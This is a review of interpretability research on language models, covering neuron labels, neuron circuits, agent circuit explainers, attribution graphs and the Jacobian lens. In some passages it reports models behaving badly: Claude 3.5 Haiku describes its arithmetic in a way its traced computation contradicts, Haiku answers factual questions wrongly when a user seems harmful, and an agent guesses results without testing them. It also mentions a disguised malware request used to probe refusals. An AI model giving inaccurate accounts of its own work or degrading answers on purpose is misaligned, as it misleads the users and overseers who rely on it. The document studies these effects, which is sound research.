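The simulation result is the most relevant to explanation because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model relies on. Vague descriptions can score well on detection. A neuron that responds to Colorado will rarely fire on random text, so "American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado". Simulation can also reward vague descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that if a neuron responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator with a broad description could predict activation at every "stop" and still produce scores that correlate highly with the real activations.

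Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the experts the model selected and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which the descriptions also predict best. This partly answers the worry about weak activations on average, but average loss can rise only slightly even when there is a large change at the one token somebody asks about.

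The result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether it holds more widely by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Sizes tested | Neurons needed per token |
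|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

According to the reply, the 7.8% excludes the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai had not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate but planned to do so with a labelling study.

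In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and asks how well findings from the texts studied hold on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A label such as "Colorado" on a prompt about Colorado fails this standard.

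### What a label leaves out

Neuron labels are already useful for some jobs that need only a few neurons reliably tracking one topic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their labels and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

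The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for each token. Someone reading one label per second would need more than three days to get through the neurons for a single token, and about 18 years for a 2,000-token answer. They would then have a list of topics, but no account of how those topics led to the answer.

The labels on that list would also describe each neuron's typical behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour on the prompt in question. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce labelled both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000. For each pole, they collected the texts with the strongest activations, had a language model propose 25 descriptions, and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations on other texts. On 100 neurons, activations predicted from the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61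 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. When a general-purpose model made the predictions instead of one trained for the task, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to only about 37% of the variation in activation, and the test consisted mostly of texts on which the neuron fires strongly. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons with a large effect on a behavior were active at levels too low for the descriptions to cover. They also found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on prompts unrelated to the Bible. A researcher who saw "bible" in a list of active neurons could mistakenly give a religious reason for an answer that had none. The most active units are also not always the most influential, as the Kobe Bryant prompt showed.

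A third gap lies between what activates a neuron and what its output does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so anyone trying to explain either answer from the descriptions would overlook a neuron that directly promoted it.

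Labelling the output as well would solve only part of this problem. Even if a neuron's label read "promotes John", a later layer might cancel that effect on a particular prompt, or a dozen other neurons might make it unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can understand each one, but no single neuron is the reason for the answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation when they write that their method describes "the what, not the how".

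### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce's next step was to connect the labelled neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started with a simple grammatical choice. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The team estimated each neuron's contribution to the gap between the two scores as

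$$\text{contribution of } i \approx \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the version with the other number, and $m$ is the score gap. The derivative measures how much the gap changes for a small change in the neuron's activation. The team computed it on a simplified model that treats gates, normalisation and attention weights as fixed at their values for that sentence. Then, in the real model, they kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set the others to their average activation. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's score gap almost perfectly, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated it.

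Two hundred is far below 286,000 mainly because the question is narrow. The average activations of the other neurons still carry whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb is likely to come next, so the circuit only has to determine whether that verb is singular or plural. Explaining why the model wrote a verb at all would take more neurons.

A question with an intermediate step gave a larger circuit. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept the 257 others that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with "particularly meaningful descriptions" and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups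 in a different model using attribution graphs, which trace transcoder features instead of neurons.

The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as the explanation predicts. Changing each of the other groups also changed the model's top prediction, except for "state", so only the labels support that group's role in the explanation. On most of 50 similar questions, changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

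These interventions are good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step, but much weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because the researchers chose those neurons for having labels that fit. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold for influence. Even among the 23, some labels fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the label "words ending in 'un'". A person can see how each might contribute, but would be unlikely to predict it from the label.

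Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically. Others at Transluce have moved away from assembling explanations neuron by neuron. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both the descriptions and the circuits, writes in *scalable end to end interpretability* that a full understanding built from the bottom up "feels very indirect and potentially impossible".

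Steinhardt prefers to train AI assistants for the task. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built one with an encoder that compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder receives only this list and learns to predict what the model will do. The decoder can then answer a user's questions about the model, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the model used the listed concepts in the way the answer describes.

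### Can AI agents do the explaining?

AI agents might be able to work through circuits that are too large for a person. They can form a hypothesis about each part, test it with code and revise it, and they can repeat this for hundreds of neurons without tiring. Their work is hard to check, though, because nobody knows the correct explanation of most circuits in real models.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers whose circuits follow known programs. One transformer computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total, and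 the researchers labelled each component with its true role.

The agent, called HyVE, receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it follows these steps:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, and runs it.
4. If the hypothesis fails, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

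HyVE then assigns each component to one of five general roles, describes what it does in this circuit, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
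| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores overstate the agents' ability. The most common role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions, which are closer to real explanations, were much weaker. Some of the failures were ordinary programming errors that newer, stronger models would probably avoid.

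The models were better at coming up with hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, nearly all the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

An agent can also reach the right description without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Researchers can check such a guess on a benchmark because they know the program each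 circuit implements. They have no known program to check against for a frontier model's answer, so a reader would have to inspect the agent's experiments to tell a tested explanation from a guess.

The benchmark circuits average about two components each, and HyVE didn't have to find them. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B. Three people rated the descriptions. Claude got eight components right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that only correlated with the correct sum for part of the calculation.

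## How much of one answer does an attribution graph capture?

Anthropic researchers found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin by circuit tracing, which comes closer than any other method to a mechanistic account of a single answer. The method produces an attribution graph, which traces one predicted token back through active features to the words of the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Some graphs have revealed steps that nobody had guessed. But every graph leaves out part of the computation, and the researchers found the graphs satisfying for fewer than half of the prompts they tried.

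### A readable copy of the model

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, so a concept that persists through ten layers needs a new feature in each. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \sum_i z_i^{(k)}\, d_i^{(k \to l)}$$

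The left side is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output at layer $l$. The number $z_i^{(k)}$ is the activation of feature $i$, which reads from layer $k$, and $d_i^{(k \to l)}$ is the vector that this feature writes at layer $l$. Haiku's largest cross-layer transcoder has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

Sharing features across layers shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues first used a separate transcoder for each layer and found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. It also hid an interaction that the separate transcoders had shown, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter explanation is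 wrong about how the model works.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all its MLPs. Small errors in one layer feed into the next, so the replacement model often drifts away from the original. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's replication on a simple mechanism got a similar result, 59%. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

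### Making the copy exact for one prompt

A copy that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and token position. They then add each difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed on that prompt.

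The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, matches the original model's output exactly. The error terms force this match however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original. In the general form of a guarantee, $\delta = 0$ over a set $D$ containing a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

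Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effects between features linear, so the researchers can calculate them exactly. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the connection's weight. The total $h_t$ is the target's input before the threshold that determines whether a feature becomes active. Sources can be features, prompt tokens or error terms, and targets can be features or the scores of output tokens. This extends the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, which covered two features at the same position. The weight also includes routes through attention heads, so part of it depends on the frozen attention weights and holds only for this prompt.

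### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other through routes of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

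where $I$ is the identity matrix. $N$ covers routes of one step, $N^2$ routes of two steps, and so on. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output, keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it, and then prune the remaining edges. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that pushed against the answer counts as influential too.

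A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do the same job. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the researchers group the three together. They do this grouping by hand because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried was good enough.

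The graph describes only the copy, so researchers test it on the original model. They change a group of features, often by setting each activation to the negative of its normal value, and check whether the effects on later features and the output match the graph. A check of a direct edge between two features will nearly always succeed, because the edge is computed from the same vectors that the experiment injects. Effects two or more steps away and changes in the model's output are better evidence.

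### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Addition suits the method unusually well because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. On most topics, they have to infer a feature's role from samples of text. When Ameisen and colleagues tried that for addition, they made many mistakes. For example, they thought a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

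The graph shows Haiku working out the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

- On the route for size, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates features for "the sum is near 92".
- On the route for the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the feature for that pair of endings. This activates features for "the sum ends in 5".

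The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The full graph is messier and includes another path of intermediate precision.

The features for particular pairs work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs them. A feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, $h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$. It follows that

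$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature were active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

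The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the rest of the last-digit route but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which is what one would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it was not precise enough to predict the new digit reliably.

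Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. The interventions support this. If Haiku carried the 1, the size of the answer would depend on the exact sum of the ones, so disabling the last-digit route should have disturbed the size more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the parts of the computation that the graph doesn't explain could include a carrying step.

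The pair feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that looks nothing like an arithmetic problem. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year of publication, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This result is better evidence of what the feature does in general than the graph for any one sum could be.

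### Influence that leads nowhere

Error terms make the copy exact but explain nothing. Each is a difference between two vectors, with no label and no incoming edges, so any path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens, weighted toward influential nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

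For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph's completeness was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along each path through the graph. For instance, if error terms supplied a fifth of the input at each step, only 64% of the influence would remain after two steps. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

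The losses can be much worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Prompts like this are among those where people most want an explanation.

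Pruning then removes more. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", with the continuation "SG", Ameisen and colleagues give the size and completeness of the graph at four settings:

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can understand 27 nodes more easily than 236, but those 27 account for little more than half of the important inputs. The published diagrams are simpler still because they leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that activate when a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much these final diagrams explain, so the diagram of how the model adds 36 and 59 has no completeness score.

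The graphs also show only active features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features are active by default when Haiku talks to a user. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them, and Haiku answers "Basketball". A standard graph of that answer would omit any feature that was completely suppressed. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, which requires some idea of what to look for.

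### Where the model looks, but not why

The graph also leaves out why an attention head attended to particular tokens, because attention is frozen. It shows only what information the head moved between them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head attended to that "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Elhage and Nanda's team described this copying circuit in 2021, so on this prompt the newer method reveals less than the older one.

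The same gap can leave out the step that most needs explaining. In another test, Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". In the graph, the answer came mainly from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", together with features that promote saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. With further work, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. But the account of how attention heads use them remained partly conjecture.

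### How well the copy predicts the original

Even the computation the graph covers may differ from what the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which connections matter most.

Another test compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same small changes. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations better.

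The successful interventions in the case studies are a more lenient test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than their normal activations. They also tended to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism exists, but it is weaker evidence of how much the mechanism contributed to the answer under normal conditions.

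### A quarter of prompts, and hours for each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a subjective judgement by people who know the tools well, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Most of the prompts were short and had a clear answer.

A readable graph can still fail to answer the question someone is asking. In one test, Haiku received a description of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and both raised the score of "chest". But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell two things a doctor would want to know about this choice: whether Haiku had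 considered how well chest pain would distinguish between the two conditions, and whether it mattered that one of them is immediately life-threatening.

Analyzing a graph is also slow. An experienced researcher can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, but follow-up experiments can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts with only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so even at an hour per token, a 2,000-token answer would take one person about a year of full-time work. In practice, a researcher would pick a few decisive tokens, such as the first word of a refusal, and would need a reason for choosing them.

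### Open tools, grouping and images

At first, only Anthropic could make these graphs, because only it had the transcoders and the software. In May 2025, it released an open-source library for making them on models with public weights, along with a website where anyone can generate a graph for their own prompt (Anthropic, 2025). Training a cross-layer transcoder still took a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a model with 9 billion parameters would require about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

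In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published software that covers the whole process, from training the transcoder to displaying the graph. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage needed for the model's activations during training from about 20 terabytes to about four. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These scores are much better than those for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so they don't show that the method itself has improved that much. The Llama model is also more than a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the software still freezes attention.

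Automation has reduced some of the manual work. CLT-Forge uses a language model to label features, though users still define the groups. Transluce's system for neuron circuits automates the grouping as well. Any grouping risks combining features that have similar labels but do different things. An Anthropic post in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both respond to "green" but promote or suppress completely different later features. Listing the later features that each one affects helped tell them apart, and made a language model modestly better at predicting which feature would change the output when steered.

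Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to images. They studied Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that converts each picture into 256 tokens and processes them alongside the text. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer, using both text and images. Features active on image tokens are hard to label because the tokens aren't words, so they also mapped which regions of the picture the model's image encoder attended to. They used the graphs to study, for example, a sum shown in a picture and the model's mistakes about a hand with six fingers. Human experts still had to assemble each circuit. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a copy of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the results are weaker evidence about the original Gemma.

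### Tracing attention

The most important addition concerns attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and add this information to attribution graphs. A head compares a query, the vector from the current position, with a key, the vector from an earlier one. If each is approximately a sum of features, the resulting score is approximately a sum over pairs:

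$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i^{\text{query}}\, f_j^{\text{key}} \,\big(d_i^{\top} W d_j\big)$$

Here $f_i^{\text{query}}$ and $f_j^{\text{key}}$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at the earlier one, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is the head's learned comparison matrix. A positive term increases attention to the earlier token, and a negative one reduces it. In the Aunt Sally passage, the decisive pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

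This fills a gap, but it makes the explanation longer. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for one head and one earlier token. Several heads may also share a task, and then no single head's pairs fully explain it. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread used such pairs to study a head that helps with rhyme by linking "gleam" to an earlier line that ended in "dream". However, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking. They propose splitting the space in which a head compares tokens into a few components that people can interpret.

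### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Attention was central to a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a collection of early results that the company asks readers to treat like a talk at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, an effect they call harm pressure.

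The harmful context doesn't seem to change which option the model treats as true. A feature that normally marks the correct option was weaker under harm pressure, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The model also doesn't seem to select the correct option as usual and then reverse the choice in a later step, because the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward were often attending to the wrong option.

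The pairs of features showed what was interfering with those heads. Normally, a "correct answer" feature at the right option combines with a "need an answer" feature at the current position to attract attention. That pair still contributed under harm pressure. But a second pair, which combined features for harmful phrases with a "decline-and-redirect" feature that is active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative, had a negative effect, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. Suppressing only the decline-and-redirect feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only where certain middle-layer heads form their queries raised accuracy just as much, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

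Weakening the harm feature on the correct option should also have removed the effect, but it didn't consistently do so. Strengthening it on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. Anthropic suggests the model may assess harm across many layers, so changing one feature isn't enough. Error terms also interacted with the decline-and-redirect feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

The study explains why Haiku does much worse on questions like these when the user seems to have harmful intentions, but not why it got any particular question wrong. Under harm pressure, Haiku still answered 62 of the 129 questions correctly (48.1%), about as many as it would have by guessing. To explain a particular error, a user would need to know why the negative pairs outweighed the positive ones on that question, when Haiku still chose the correct answer on 62 others. With the decline-and-redirect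 feature suppressed, Haiku still got about nine questions wrong, and those errors must have some other cause.

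## What can be read from a frontier model's internal state as it answers?

Attribution graphs take hours of work per prompt and need a transcoder for the model being studied. Two newer methods from Anthropic are quicker to apply. Each converts one activation, the residual stream at a single token and layer, into words. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs. Anthropic has applied both to large Claude models, including Opus 4.6. Neither method shows how the model got from the prompt to the answer, so each supports a narrower claim about the answer than its readable output suggests.

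### The Jacobian lens

An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$, the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, to the residual stream at earlier layers. It works fairly well near the end of the model but often returns nonsense at earlier layers, because they represent information in different directions. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this difference.

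The correction comes from derivatives. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one position, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects for small changes. Anthropic's researchers averaged it over positions in 1,000 prompts, which they sampled from text similar to a model's training data:

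$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial x_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $x_{t'}^{(L)}$ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The result is one matrix per layer, which researchers can reuse on any prompt. To read an activation $x$, they multiply it by the matrix and treat the product as if it were the final vector:

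$$\mathrm{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l\, x)\big)$$

The function "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before it scores tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

### Why average over a thousand prompts?

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", Claude Sonnet 4.5 first has to work out that the animal is a spider. On this prompt, strengthening "spider" in the residual stream should raise the score of "8", so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link spiders to the number 8. In a text about horror films, the same change would favour other words. In both contexts, though, it makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging the Jacobians across contexts keeps this shared effect and largely cancels out the effects specific to one context.

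The J-lens averages across prompts, whereas an attribution graph measures influence on one prompt and doesn't carry over to others. If "spider" is near the top of a J-lens readout, an activation like this one generally disposes the model to say "spider", now or later. We can't yet tell what the model was doing with the concept on this prompt, because the averaging has removed that information.

The readouts can still reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In another test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

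### Swapping a spider for an ant

To find out whether the model uses a concept that appears in the readout, researchers have to intervene. Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. On the spider prompt, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

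They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first represented the spider and then used it to get the number, and that the swap didn't just change the answer directly because the "spider" vector contained some "8".

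The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so the J-lens does not show most of what the model represents.

That small part affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. The researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each representation into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect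 had passed through the J-space at later layers.

### Concepts that are present but unused

A successful swap on one question doesn't mean that every word in a readout contributes to the answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language in its internal state, for example from Spanish to French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both tasks, but the swap shows that it wasn't the reason the model continued in Spanish.

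A concept can also affect an answer without appearing in the readout. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the character count. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked the model for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

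The researchers' explanation is that the J-space carries information the model needs to report or use flexibly, while routine processing bypasses it. They can't predict which kind of processing a new task will involve. A readout therefore supports a claim about why the model gave an answer only after a swap on that prompt has changed the answer as expected. A word's absence from the readout is almost no evidence about how the model reached its answer.

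### Single words and noisy layers

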